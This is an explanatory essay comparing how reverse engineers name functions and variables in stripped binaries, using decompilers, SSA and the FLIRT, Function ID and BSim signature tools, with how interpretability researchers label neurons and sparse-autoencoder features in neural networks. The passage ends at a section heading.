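# Naming functions and variables in stripped binaries and labeling features in neural networks

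## Stripped binaries, network features and what a name claims

Reverse engineering a program means working out what it does from the file a computer runs, without the source code. That file holds machine instructions and data, but it usually lacks the names that the programmers gave to functions (blocks of code that each do one job) and variables (places that hold a value), so the reverse engineer has to supply names while reading. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, try to explain how a trained neural network computes its output by examining the numbers inside it. They also spend a good deal of effort naming parts that have no names.

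Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and its first explicit definition, in 2021, likened the work to turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code", as *Mechanistic?* (2024) recounts. Olah set out the correspondence in 2022 in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A network's parameters, the numbers that training fixes, correspond to a program's binary. The values the network computes along the way correspond to the program's memory, and a neuron or a feature direction corresponds to a variable. Olah pointed out that reverse engineers lack variable names, and that before they can supply them they must decide how to divide memory into variables.

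### One function, compiled and stripped

Here is a short function in the programming language C that copies the contents of a data packet to a safe place and prints a message.

```c
struct packet { unsigned length; char body[60]; };

/* keep the newest packet for the log */
void save_packet(struct packet *pkt)
{
    if (pkt->length > 60)
        return;
    memcpy(last_body, pkt->body, pkt->length);
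    printf("saved %u bytes\n", pkt->length);
}
```

The C standard library supplies `memcpy`, which copies a given number of bytes, and `printf`, which prints text. The programmer wrote the rest.

A compiler such as GCC or Clang turns this into machine code. According to Abusabha and Hwang's *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), the compiler checks the source, translates it into an intermediate form, optimizes that form and generates instructions, and a linker then joins the pieces into one executable file. The comment disappears at the start. The field names go too, because the instructions locate each field by its distance from the start of the record, with `length` at the beginning and `body` four bytes later. To optimize the code, the compiler may also inline a small function, copying its instructions into each place that calls it, which may leave no separate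 function to name.

The names `save_packet` and `last_body` survive compilation because the compiler records them as symbols, which are entries in a table that tie a name to an address. A Linux executable, which uses the ELF format, typically has two such tables. According to O'Reilly's *ELF symbols*, `.dynsym` holds names that refer to outside libraries, such as `printf`, while `.symtab` repeats those and adds the program's own functions and global variables. A programmer can also have the compiler include debug information, which links the machine code to the source's names, types and line numbers.

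Stripping deletes most of this. The manual for the usual Linux tool, GNU's *strip(1)*, lists `--strip-debug`, which removes only the debugging symbols, and the more thorough `--strip-all`. Even after `--strip-all`, `.dynsym` stays in a program that relies on shared libraries, because the system has to look up `memcpy` and `printf` by name when it loads the program. A program that carries its own copy of the library code doesn't need this lookup, so `--strip-all` removes the library's names too.

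A decompiler, such as Hex-Rays or Ghidra, works in the opposite direction. It decodes the instructions, reconstructs the paths that execution can take, infers types from the way the code handles each value, and prints C-like code. For the stripped function the result would look roughly like this:

```c
void sub_1169(unsigned int *a1)
{
    if (*a1 <= 60) {
        memcpy(&unk_4060, a1 + 1, *a1);
        printf("saved %u bytes\n", *a1);
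    }
}
```

The decompiler built the placeholders `sub_1169` and `unk_4060` from addresses, and `a1` means the first argument. The logic is intact, as are the constant 60, the message and the two library names. The third argument of `memcpy` is always a number of bytes, so the value at the start of `a1` must be a length, which is consistent with the message. But nothing left in the file shows that the data is a packet. A reverse engineer who named the function `save_record` would have read the evidence as well as one who guessed `save_packet`.

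Types survive compilation only a little better than names. The record has become a pointer to plain integers. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar case, in which a structure with two members, `x` and `y`, is decompiled as an array of two numbers. A reader might guess that the array holds a point but still not know which number is which coordinate, or whether the coordinates are Cartesian or polar. Sizes can also be ambiguous. If a three-byte array precedes a four-byte integer, the compiler inserts one unused byte to keep the integer aligned, and the decompiler cannot distinguish that layout from a four-byte array whose last element the program never uses.

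Chen and colleagues describe comments, variable names and custom types as "technically impossible to recover". Software can still predict them, because programmers tend to write similar code, with similar names, in similar situations. People in the field use "recovery" for both retrieving and predicting information, so a recovered name is often a well-informed guess.

### Neurons, features and the sparse autoencoder

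A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Most layers contain a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" for one unit in the middle of such a block. For each token, a neuron outputs a single number, called its activation. A block with 512 neurons therefore produces a vector of 512 activations per token, which is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

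The obvious plan is to name the neurons one at a time. It runs into trouble because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their alternative unit is the feature, a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed recipe of amounts across all the neurons, and the hope is that each recipe stands for one property. The vector for a token is then approximately a weighted sum of a few directions:

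```
x ≈ c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …
```

Here x is the list of neuron activations, each d is the direction of one feature, each f(x) is the strength of that feature on this token, and c is a constant offset. One feature Bricken and colleagues studied is active on Arabic script. In its direction, 27 neurons have weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three weights largest in magnitude are negative. Someone checking the 512 neurons one at a time would have missed the feature. When the team searched for neurons with Arabic text among their twenty strongest examples, they found only one, and just one of its twenty examples was Arabic.

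Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns them from a large sample of activations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, who trained a set of them on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

```
encoder:   f(x) = σ(Wx + b)
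decoder:   x̂ = Df(x) + c
loss:      ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁
```

The encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix W, adds b and applies a function σ. The simplest choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder's output f(x) has one entry per feature. The decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂, using the matrix D, whose columns are the feature directions. Training lowers the loss, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the feature strengths. The researcher picks the constant λ.

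The method needs the second term, the penalty, because an SAE has more features than the layer has neurons, so there are endlessly many ways to write the same x as a sum of directions. (Bricken and colleagues mostly studied 4,096 features for 512 neurons, and went as high as 131,072.) The penalty favors sums that use few directions. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a loophole in it. Dividing the encoder's weights and biases by a hundred and multiplying D by a hundred reduces the penalty a hundredfold without changing the reconstruction. Researchers prevent this either by holding every column of D at length one or by weighting each feature's strength by the length of its column.

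He and colleagues avoid the problem by penalizing the number of active features, which rescaling cannot shrink, instead of their total strength. Their version of σ, called JumpReLU, leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Each feature has its own learned threshold. Because the number of active features does not change smoothly as a threshold moves, ordinary gradient-based training gives no signal about where to put the thresholds, and the team had to use an approximation. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the three models they covered, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, aiming for 80 or 160 active at a time.

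The training rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts. None of these formulas measures whether a person can understand those parts, so that has to be tested separately. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE had worked, found nothing satisfactory, and relied on a mix of measurements and manual inspection of the features.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, note that most current interpretability tools work with learned features, other directions or separate models that describe activations, and that few work with neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, objects that researchers who use an SAE end up studying this second model instead of the original, and argues that neurons are mostly legible as they are. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026)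 reports that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact, even though they need a smaller share of their neurons. Whether researchers use neurons or learned features, someone still has to describe each one in words.

### Identity, role and description

A name can make at least three different claims, and people often slide from one to another without noticing.

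An identity claim is about where code came from. Identifying a stripped function as `inflate`, the decompression function in the widely used compression library zlib, means claiming that its instructions were compiled from zlib's source code for that function. The claim is false if they came from anywhere else, even from a rival library that unpacks exactly the same files. Partial evidence is easy to find because zlib's source includes a copyright notice containing the word "inflate", and text of that kind survives stripping. The notice suggests that zlib is somewhere in the program, but it doesn't identify which function is `inflate`. The notice's absence would prove little, because a patch to the Linux kernel deleted it from the kernel's copy of zlib.

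Calling a variable a length is a claim about its role, meaning what the rest of the program does with its value. In the example above, the call to `memcpy` supports the claim. It would be false if the program used the value as a date or an account number. Names also commonly mislead by being nearly right. In some formats, the length field counts the header as well as the contents, so a reverse engineer who names it `body_length` makes a mistake that the more cautious `length` would avoid.

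A role claim about a neuron or feature concerns its effect on the model's output, and can be refuted by intervening. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero and found that the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. If the predictions had not changed, the feature would have had no demonstrated role in them, however reliably it activated on Arabic text. The test is informative because the SAE learned only from the layer's activations and had no access to their downstream effects.

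A feature's description is a claim about which inputs activate it, such as "this fires on legal citations". The claim can be wrong because the feature fires on other things or because it fails to fire on legal citations, and real features tend to do a little of both. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active. That figure is 25% among the feature's weakest activations and 98% among those above a strength of 5. The feature also missed some Arabic, including five instances of the prefix "al-", where a different feature fired. So "fires on Arabic script" describes the strong activations well but the weak ones poorly, and calling it true or false requires specifying a threshold first.

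A description of when a neuron activates can entirely omit the neuron's role. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model toward the word "John", both when the subject is a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. That description might be accurate about the inputs, but it would be no use to someone who wanted to know what the neuron is for.

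Function names have the same ambiguity. The name `inflate` can mean that a function is zlib's code or only that it decompresses data, and a reverse engineer may have excellent evidence that it decompresses data but none that it came from zlib.

### Features have no original name

A programmer chose the name `save_packet`, and a record of it may still exist. To keep such a record, GNU's manual recommends saving the debug information in a separate file, stripping the executable, and adding a link between the two. A reverse engineer may never see that file, but the function did have an original name. Researchers who want to test a naming method can collect original names in bulk by compiling public source code with debug information and then stripping a copy.

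A feature has no such file. Training adjusted the model's parameters to predict text, and a second round adjusted the SAE to rebuild the model's activations, but nobody ever wrote down what a direction was for. Bricken and colleagues refer to their Arabic feature as A/1/3450, which records the model, the training run and a position in the dictionary.

The original name of a function or variable may be uninformative or wrong. Programmers call things `tmp`, and they change what a function does without renaming it. From the original name, we can learn what the programmer called the function, but we can learn its role only if the programmer was careful. A neural network feature has no original name, so its label has to rest entirely on how the feature behaves.

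Functions and features differ in more than the missing word. `save_packet` was also a unit before anyone compiled it, because its author decided where it began and ended. Researchers have not settled whether features are units in that sense, or how to define a feature. Olah considers the definition "a meaningful property of the input that the network encodes as a direction" but finds it too human-centered, because it excludes features that people do not understand. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad, because a detector for "cars and cats" would count as much as a detector for cars. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation divides, but admits that this is fuzzier.

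Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description applied afterward. They do have one piece of evidence for the first view. In a second model, they found a feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature. A match like this is about as close as a feature comes to having an identity that someone could check. But the two models had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting points, so the match may reflect the data as much as anything general about networks.

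The contrast with programs has exceptions. Compilers create their own temporary variables, and decompilers print some of these alongside the programmer's. These temporaries never had names in the source, so a reverse engineer who wants a better name than `v7` for one of them has no original to recover, just as an interpretability researcher has none for a feature.

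## Deciding what to name when one location holds several meanings

An x86-64 processor has sixteen general-purpose registers, the small, fast storage locations that its instructions work on. Functions often have more variables than that, so compilers reuse the same register for different variables in different stretches of code. A single name for a register is therefore usually wrong for part of the function. Each stretch needs its own name, and either the decompiler or the reverse engineer has to find where it begins and ends. A neuron can also have several meanings, but they aren't divided into successive stretches like these.

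### How variables share a register

Here is a companion to `save_packet`. It copies a packet's contents and then adds up all sixty bytes of the buffer. (Assume that its caller has already checked the length.)

```c
int save_and_sum(struct packet *pkt)
{
    unsigned len = pkt->length;
    memcpy(last_body, pkt->body, len);
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 60; i++)
        sum += last_body[i];
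    return sum;
}
```

In simplified notation, a compiler might turn it into this:

```
1   edx = the four bytes at rdi
2   call memcpy(last_body, rdi + 4, edx)
3   eax = 0
4   edx = 0
5   eax = eax + last_body[edx]
6   edx = edx + 1
7   if edx < 60, go to line 5
8   return eax
```

The register `edx` holds the packet's length on lines 1 and 2, and the loop index from line 4 on.

Compilers decide which variables can share a register by computing their live ranges. A variable is live at a point in the code if the program might still read its current value, and its live range is the set of all such points. The live range of `len` ends at line 2, while `sum` is live from line 3 to line 8 and `i` from line 4 to line 7. Two variables interfere if their live ranges overlap, because a shared register would then lose one of the values.

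The compiler treats each variable as a dot, draws a line between every pair that interferes, and colors the dots so that no line joins two of the same color. Each color stands for a register. In this function the only lines join `pkt` to `len` and `sum` to `i`, so two colors would be enough. The compiler uses a third register because, by Linux convention, a function receives its first argument in `rdi` and returns its result in `eax`. The same convention puts the third argument of a call in `edx`, which is why `len` is there.

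When a large function runs out of registers, the compiler moves some variables to the stack, an area of memory where each running function gets its own block of slots. Variables can share a slot if they are never needed at the same time. For example, a temporary buffer in one branch of an `if` may occupy the same bytes as an unrelated buffer in the other branch.

### Splitting the register again

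A decompiler can recover the live ranges from the machine code. Liveness analysis works backward. A register is live just before an instruction if the instruction reads it, or if the register is live just afterward and the instruction doesn't overwrite it. At line 8 nothing will read `edx` again. Line 7 reads it, so it is live there, and likewise before lines 6 and 5. Line 4 overwrites it without reading it, so just before line 4 it is dead. Then line 2 reads it, which makes it live again between lines 1 and 2. The dead stretch around line 3 separates the two uses. (Because line 7 can jump back to line 5, the decompiler has to repeat the pass until the answer stops changing.)

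Static single assignment, or SSA, puts the same information in a handier form. Every write to the register gets its own numbered version:

```
1   edx₁ = the four bytes at rdi
2   call memcpy(last_body, rdi + 4, edx₁)
4   edx₂ = 0
5   edx₃ = φ(edx₂, edx₄)
    eax = eax + last_body[edx₃]
6   edx₄ = edx₃ + 1
7   if edx₄ < 60, go to line 5
```

The symbol φ marks a place where two paths meet. It stands for `edx₂` when execution arrives from line 4, and for `edx₄` when execution jumps back from line 7. Versions joined by a φ belong to one variable, so `edx₂`, `edx₃` and `edx₄` are the same variable, separate from `edx₁`. The decompiler can print two placeholders, which the reverse engineer can rename `len` and `i`. Abusabha and Hwang describe Boomerang, an open-source decompiler, as built around this representation.

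The split depends only on which writes can reach which reads, so the decompiler can make it without any information about what the values mean, such as that one is a length. The split holds for every run of the program, including unobserved runs.

### Where decompilers merge and multiply variables

That guarantee applies to the flow of values, which sometimes merges variables the programmer kept separate. Suppose the programmer had written `unsigned left = len;` and then counted `left` down to zero without reading `len` again. The compiler would probably drop the copy and keep both in `edx`. The countdown would then start from the length itself, so the analysis would find one variable where the source had two, and the name `length` would be right only until the loop began. Stack slots are also difficult because once a program has passed a slot's address to another function, the decompiler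 often can't tell when the last read takes place.

Decompilers also produce variables that are not in the source code. Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, compared 235 decompiled functions with their source, using four decompilers. Leaving aside missing names and types, they found over a thousand defects and sorted them into 52 kinds. In one of their examples, the original function fills in four fields of a structure and returns nothing. The decompiled version writes to addresses 0, 8, 16 and 24 bytes past `a1`, copies `a1` into a new variable called `result`, and returns it. The register for return values probably still held the pointer when the function ended, so the decompiler treated it as a return value. Giving `result` a better name would not fix this mistake and would make it more convincing.

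A decompiler may also print each field of a structure on the stack as a separate local variable. The fields sit at fixed positions in the function's block of memory, just as separate variables would, so the decompiler may not group them if no instruction handles the structure as a whole. The reverse engineer then has to notice that `v3` and `v4` belong to the same structure.

Language models can clean up some of this. *FidelityGPT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that flags suspicious lines, retrieves similar examples of known defects and asks a model for a correction. One test case is a search function whose source has two local variables, `temp` and `i`. The decompiler added a third, `result`, and the tool removed it. To decide that a variable is redundant, the tool has to check all its uses, which may be far apart. In another function, the decompiler defines `v23` on line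 23 and uses it on line 501. The tool splits long functions into chunks to suit the model, so it first traces the dependencies between variables and includes them with each chunk.

On 620 pairs of functions, the tool detected defects with 89% accuracy and 83% precision. Zhou and colleagues report a fix rate of 94% and a "corrected fix rate" of 64%, compared with 83% and 37% for DeGPT, an earlier tool. The corrected fix rate presumably excludes repairs that changed the code without making it right. The tool doesn't look for missing variables, such as the lost boundary between `len` and `left`, because detecting those requires the source code.

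### Three features in two neurons

Neurons can combine meanings without taking turns. Superposition is the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons: a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, for Arabic script, legal citations and recipes, with directions spaced evenly around a circle. If every active feature has strength 1, the neurons' activations are:

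| Active on this token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1 | 0 |
| Citations | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recipes | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Arabic and citations | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron has a simple label. You can read off a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's row and adding the results. On a token with only citations, this gives 1 for citations and −0.5 for each of the other features. Setting negative readings to zero then leaves the right answer. On a token with both Arabic and citations, those two features each read 0.5 instead of 1. On a token with all three features, the activations cancel, so the token looks the same as one with no features.

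So the arrangement works only if features are rarely active together. A real layer has thousands of neurons, with room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and each overlap causes much smaller errors than it does here.

A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, if one feature is at (0.71, 0.71) and another is at (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features. Each feature can still be read exactly, because two dimensions have room for two directions at right angles. Finding a polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

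### What a sparse autoencoder splits and absorbs

An SAE could find the three directions in the toy example if most tokens had one active feature, but it would still make mistakes. For Arabic plus citations, the correct description with the lowest sparsity penalty is strength 1 for each. But the encoder can apply only one multiplication and a threshold, and no choice of weights gives the right strengths for each feature alone and for every pair. No method could recover the features when all three are active together.

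*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two problems that come with larger dictionaries. In feature splitting, what might have been one feature for mathematics becomes several, for algebra, geometry and so on. In feature absorption, a general feature stops activating on some of the cases it should cover. For example, a feature for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short", because a feature specific to "short" has taken over that part of the signal. The general feature now means "starts with S, except for certain words". A brief label is very likely to omit the exceptions, especially if the person writing it looks only at text where the feature is active.

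Absorption follows from the training objective. Suppose the token "short" has an S component of strength 3 and, at right angles to it, a component of strength 4 for everything else about the word. Two separate features have a total strength of 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature pointing in the combined direction has strength √(3² + 4²) = 5 and rebuilds the token equally well, so a penalty on total strength favors it. A penalty on the number of active features also favors the combined feature, because it uses one feature instead of two. Jin and colleagues prove this in general for two features, so the count-based penalty that closes the rescaling loophole does not prevent absorption.

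Their remedy is an extra penalty, computed over a batch of tokens, on features with similar directions that share one concept. In the two-feature analysis, this penalty discourages absorption only when the relative strengths of the components meet a certain condition. In an SAE with 65,536 features, the condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

It is harder to say whether splitting is an error. Jin and colleagues object that it hides the general concept the model really uses and wastes room in the dictionary. But a model may well use algebra and geometry separately too, in which case the finer features are worth labeling. The objective doesn't determine whether the general or the finer level is right.

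### Several labels for one neuron

Another option is to keep the neuron and give it more than one label. PRISM, a method from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025), collects 1,000 text excerpts from across the top 1% of a neuron's activations, which gives more varied text than taking only the very strongest. A second model converts each excerpt to a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and k-means clustering divides the points into five groups. A language model then labels each group using the twenty excerpts in it that activate the neuron most strongly.

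One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, had earlier been judged "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM gave it labels for quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

PRISM always produces five labels, whether or not the neuron has five meanings. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar the labels are to each other, and count a neuron with dissimilar labels as more polysemantic. They also tested how well the labels fit by measuring the probability that text written to match a label activates the neuron more than ordinary text does, where chance is 0.5. The best of the five labels averaged 0.85, but the best of five labels borrowed from other neurons still reached 0.65, because picking the best of five raises the score of any set. Averaged over all five, PRISM's labels scored 0.65 and borrowed ones 0.52. So PRISM usually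 finds at least one good label, but its typical label is much weaker.

*NeuronScope* (2026) adds a feedback loop that revises the labels against the neuron's activations, and reports better predictions than methods that write a description in one pass. PRISM uses a separate model to group texts by similarity, so the network being labeled may respond identically to two of the groups, or differently to texts within one group.

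### The 2026 case for neurons

In 2026 several researchers argued that neurons needed much less untangling than the field had assumed. Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main role, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards all changed in between, so the 1.7% and 90% figures don't measure a single trend.

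Much of the argument over whether a neuron has several meanings is about what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a pattern called recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns during training by building on those it already detects. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The last step looks arbitrary to someone who sees the neuron only at the end of training. In other cases, the apparent mix of meanings came from the tool used to study the neuron. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated meanings because the tool covered only the preceding text, until someone noticed that the neuron often fired when "boat" was about to come next.

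Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, the image model that supplied much of the early evidence for superposition. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easily interpretable, where almost none had been. This is good evidence that the original model's neurons were hard to interpret for reasons other than there being too few of them. It is less direct evidence about language models, for which the 90% figure depends, as Cammarata says, on how many of the weaker activations one examines and on what one counts as a single thing.

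In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows program, judged neurons by what they contribute to the output. Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to this stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted those vectors with the Jacobian lens, a method for reading out the concepts present in the middle of a model, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

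The words "at once" matter because the "John" neuron responds to unrelated inputs but makes one contribution, so it counts in favor of neurons on this test. The result also depends on the lens, which averages over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of those positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and built an improved lens.

Two other 2026 works support the same view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces an output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the neurons, where it would create too much noise. If so, individual neurons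 could be named, but a single location in the residual stream could still hold several meanings.

The reply from inneratom-ai suggests that neurons can look selective partly because of how the tokens were sorted. In some models, a router sends each token to a few "experts", which are separate groups of neurons. In two such models, the experts' neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens routed to them. Sorting the same tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and warns that the result may not carry over.

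### Taking turns and overlapping

If Shone and Dunlap are right that a polysemantic neuron's meanings mostly appear on different tokens, the neuron is more like a shared register than it would be under superposition. But a register's meaning changes at a particular instruction. In the example, line 4 overwrites the length, and every later read gets the index. There is no corresponding instruction for a neuron, which adds the same vector to the residual stream whichever input activated it. Later layers can separate its meanings only by using what the many other active neurons have added. In the largest Gemma 3 model, inneratom-ai found that keeping the predictions nearly intact takes about 286,000 neurons on each token.

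Programs sometimes store several meanings in one place at the same time. A `flags` variable may use one bit for "compressed" and another for "encrypted". Because each flag has its own bit and the code that tests a flag checks only that bit, a reverse engineer can name each one. But in the two-neuron example, the features overlap and some information is lost.

The closest counterpart to SSA is a method from Tigges and colleagues, who group a neuron's activations by the upstream neurons that drive them and the downstream neurons that use them, and call each group a mode. They found that most neurons have a single or dominant mode, though some are polysemantic. These modes are a better basis for separate labels than similarity between texts because they follow the flow of values, as a decompiler does. But the researchers trace that flow only on sampled text, whereas SSA covers every path through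 the code. For example, a Colorado neuron has a rare second mode for tornadoes that a smaller sample could easily have missed.

Even if features were correctly separated, the connections between them would be hard to interpret. In a program, a cross-reference records where one location calls or uses another, and it corresponds to an actual instruction or address. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that features have to communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them all apart. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a large weight between them, and someone who labeled one from its connection to the other would be describing a side effect of the shared dimensions.

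## Recognizing known library functions by signature

Much of the code in a typical program is library code that also appears in other programs. A reverse engineer who recognizes a stripped function as a copy of a known library function can take its name from the library's symbols instead of working it out from the instructions. Hex-Rays, the company behind the decompiler, also makes IDA, a disassembler (a tool that lists a program's machine instructions). Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0* dates IDA's recognition system, FLIRT, to 1996. The company's early analysis found that about half the functions in real programs came from libraries. A "Hello, world!" program built with one compiler contained 58 library functions and one function written by the programmer.

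### How FLIRT matches a function

Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* describes the algorithm. A signature starts with the first 32 bytes of the compiled function. Some of these bytes differ between programs, mainly because they hold addresses that the linker fills in when it lays out the program. FLIRT masks those bytes so they match any value. IDA then checks each place in the program where a library function might begin against the signatures.

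Many functions open with the same instructions, so FLIRT stores the patterns as a tree. Here is part of one, with most of the bytes left out:

```
55 8B EC
    1E
        07 8A …     _biosdisk
        B4
            1A …    _setdta
            2F …    _findfirst
    56 1E B8 …      _chmod, _access
```

Each byte that IDA reads eliminates whole branches, so the number of comparisons grows logarithmically with the number of functions. The last line holds two functions with identical 32-byte patterns. To tell them apart, FLIRT computes a CRC16, a 16-bit checksum, over the bytes from the 33rd up to the next masked byte. The checksum covers 20 bytes of `_chmod` and 18 of `_access`.

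Sometimes the checksum can't distinguish two functions either. In `tolower` and `toupper`, which change the case of a letter, only three bytes come before the next masked one, and they are the same in both functions. FLIRT then checks a later byte, which is 00 in `tolower` and FF in `toupper`.

The functions `strlwr` and `strupr`, which change the case of a whole string, are harder to separate because all their unmasked bytes are the same. `strlwr` calls `tolower` and `strupr` calls `toupper`, but FLIRT masks the address of the called function. So the signature also records the name of the function that the one being matched should call. If IDA hasn't yet identified that called function, it postpones the decision and makes a second pass.

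### Collisions, and why a miss is better

In one library, `remove` and `unlink`, which both delete a file, have the same unmasked bytes and refer to the same names. Hex-Rays calls this a collision and reports that it happens surprisingly often, especially in C++ libraries. A reverse engineer can't tell from the function's bytes which name the programmer used, but either name correctly describes what the function does. Whoever builds the FLIRT signature file chooses whether to keep one of the names or leave the function out.

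Hex-Rays suggested that only artificial intelligence could resolve collisions. But a language model would have no more evidence inside the function than FLIRT does, so at best it could predict from the surrounding code whether the programmer was more likely to call `remove` or `unlink`.

FLIRT's designers considered a false match worse than a miss. A missed function keeps its placeholder name, so the reverse engineer can see that it still needs attention, but people skip a misidentified function because it looks finished. The error can also spread, since misidentifying `tolower` would lead IDA to misidentify `strlwr`.

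FLIRT is designed to avoid false matches. It has no signatures for functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer to an external name. Its designers give the example of a five-instruction function that just returns zero, which would match in many places. Each compiler gets its own signature file, and IDA picks the file by recognizing the compiler's startup code. This caution makes FLIRT miss some functions, and so does its exact matching, because another compiler or setting may produce different bytes from the same source.

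Before IDA 9.5, FLIRT could use the name of a called function to help identify its caller. FLIRT 2.0, introduced in that version, also uses references in the other direction. According to Hex-Rays' *Overview*, the new signatures record the references that a library function makes, so once IDA has recognized the function, it can name the code and data those references point to. These include helper functions that never had a signature and the library's global variables, tables and strings. Old signature files still work, but adding the references requires rebuilding them from the original library. Because the extra names depend on the function match, a false match can now put wrong names on several things at once.

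### Ghidra's two alternatives

Ghidra, the US National Security Agency's reverse engineering tool, has a comparable feature called Function ID. It computes two hashes of the whole function instead of its first 32 bytes. The full hash covers each instruction's operation and registers but ignores the values of constants. The specific hash also includes constants that don't appear to be addresses. If a library's author changed the limit in `save_packet` from 60 to 100, the full hash would probably stay the same and the specific hash would change. Both hashes change if the compiler chooses a different register.

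Markarian (2023), in *Function Identification Threats in Embedded Systems*, tested how well Function ID could distinguish 30 compilations of zlib, which varied in version, compiler and settings. Markarian built databases from the libraries and searched for matches in the test binaries. Two-thirds of the compilations had more matches with their own binaries than with any others. None had more with another compilation's binaries, so the remaining third must have tied. Function ID can therefore often identify which build of a library a program contains. This sensitivity is a drawback for naming, because a database made from the wrong build will miss functions, though the experiment doesn't show how many.

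BSim, short for Behavioral Similarity, does not require exact matches. According to Quarkslab, a security company that studied Ghidra's source code, BSim first translates the function into Ghidra's processor-independent code and removes much of what the compiler added, such as stack handling. The�result is in SSA form.

BSim then gives each value a hash based on its size and the operation that produced it. In three rounds, it mixes each value's hash with the hashes of that operation's inputs, so the final hash describes a tree of operations up to three steps back. Other hashes combine these values with the branches that lead to them. The function's fingerprint is the collection of all its hashes, which are called features in BSim but are unrelated to the features of a neural network.

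To compare functions A and B, BSim gives every feature a weight, a in one function and b in the other, and computes:

```
score(A, B) = Σ min(a, b)² / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)
```

The sum covers only the features that both functions have. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two full weight vectors, so unshared features lower the score. Rare features weigh more than common ones, and each repetition of a feature adds less weight than the last. The rarity weights range only from about 0.67 to 1, and the formula squares them, so the most common feature still counts nearly half as much as the rarest.

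Suppose a function is a chain of ten operations, each using the previous one's result. If a compiler substitutes a different fifth operation, and Ghidra's cleanup doesn't undo the change, the features for operations five to eight will differ and the other six will still match. With equal weights, and ignoring branches, the score is 0.6, whereas a Function ID hash would fail to match.

Quarkslab lists the situations in which BSim is weakest. Very small functions have too few features to compare. Heavy inlining gives a function a shape unlike the original's. The weights may also suit some kinds of software poorly, since nobody has published which programs they came from. A high score means only that two functions compute their results in similar ways, not that they are the same function. BSim might match zlib's `inflate` to a modified copy, but probably not to a rival library's decompressor,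 since two teams rarely write the same trees of operations.

### Searching source code

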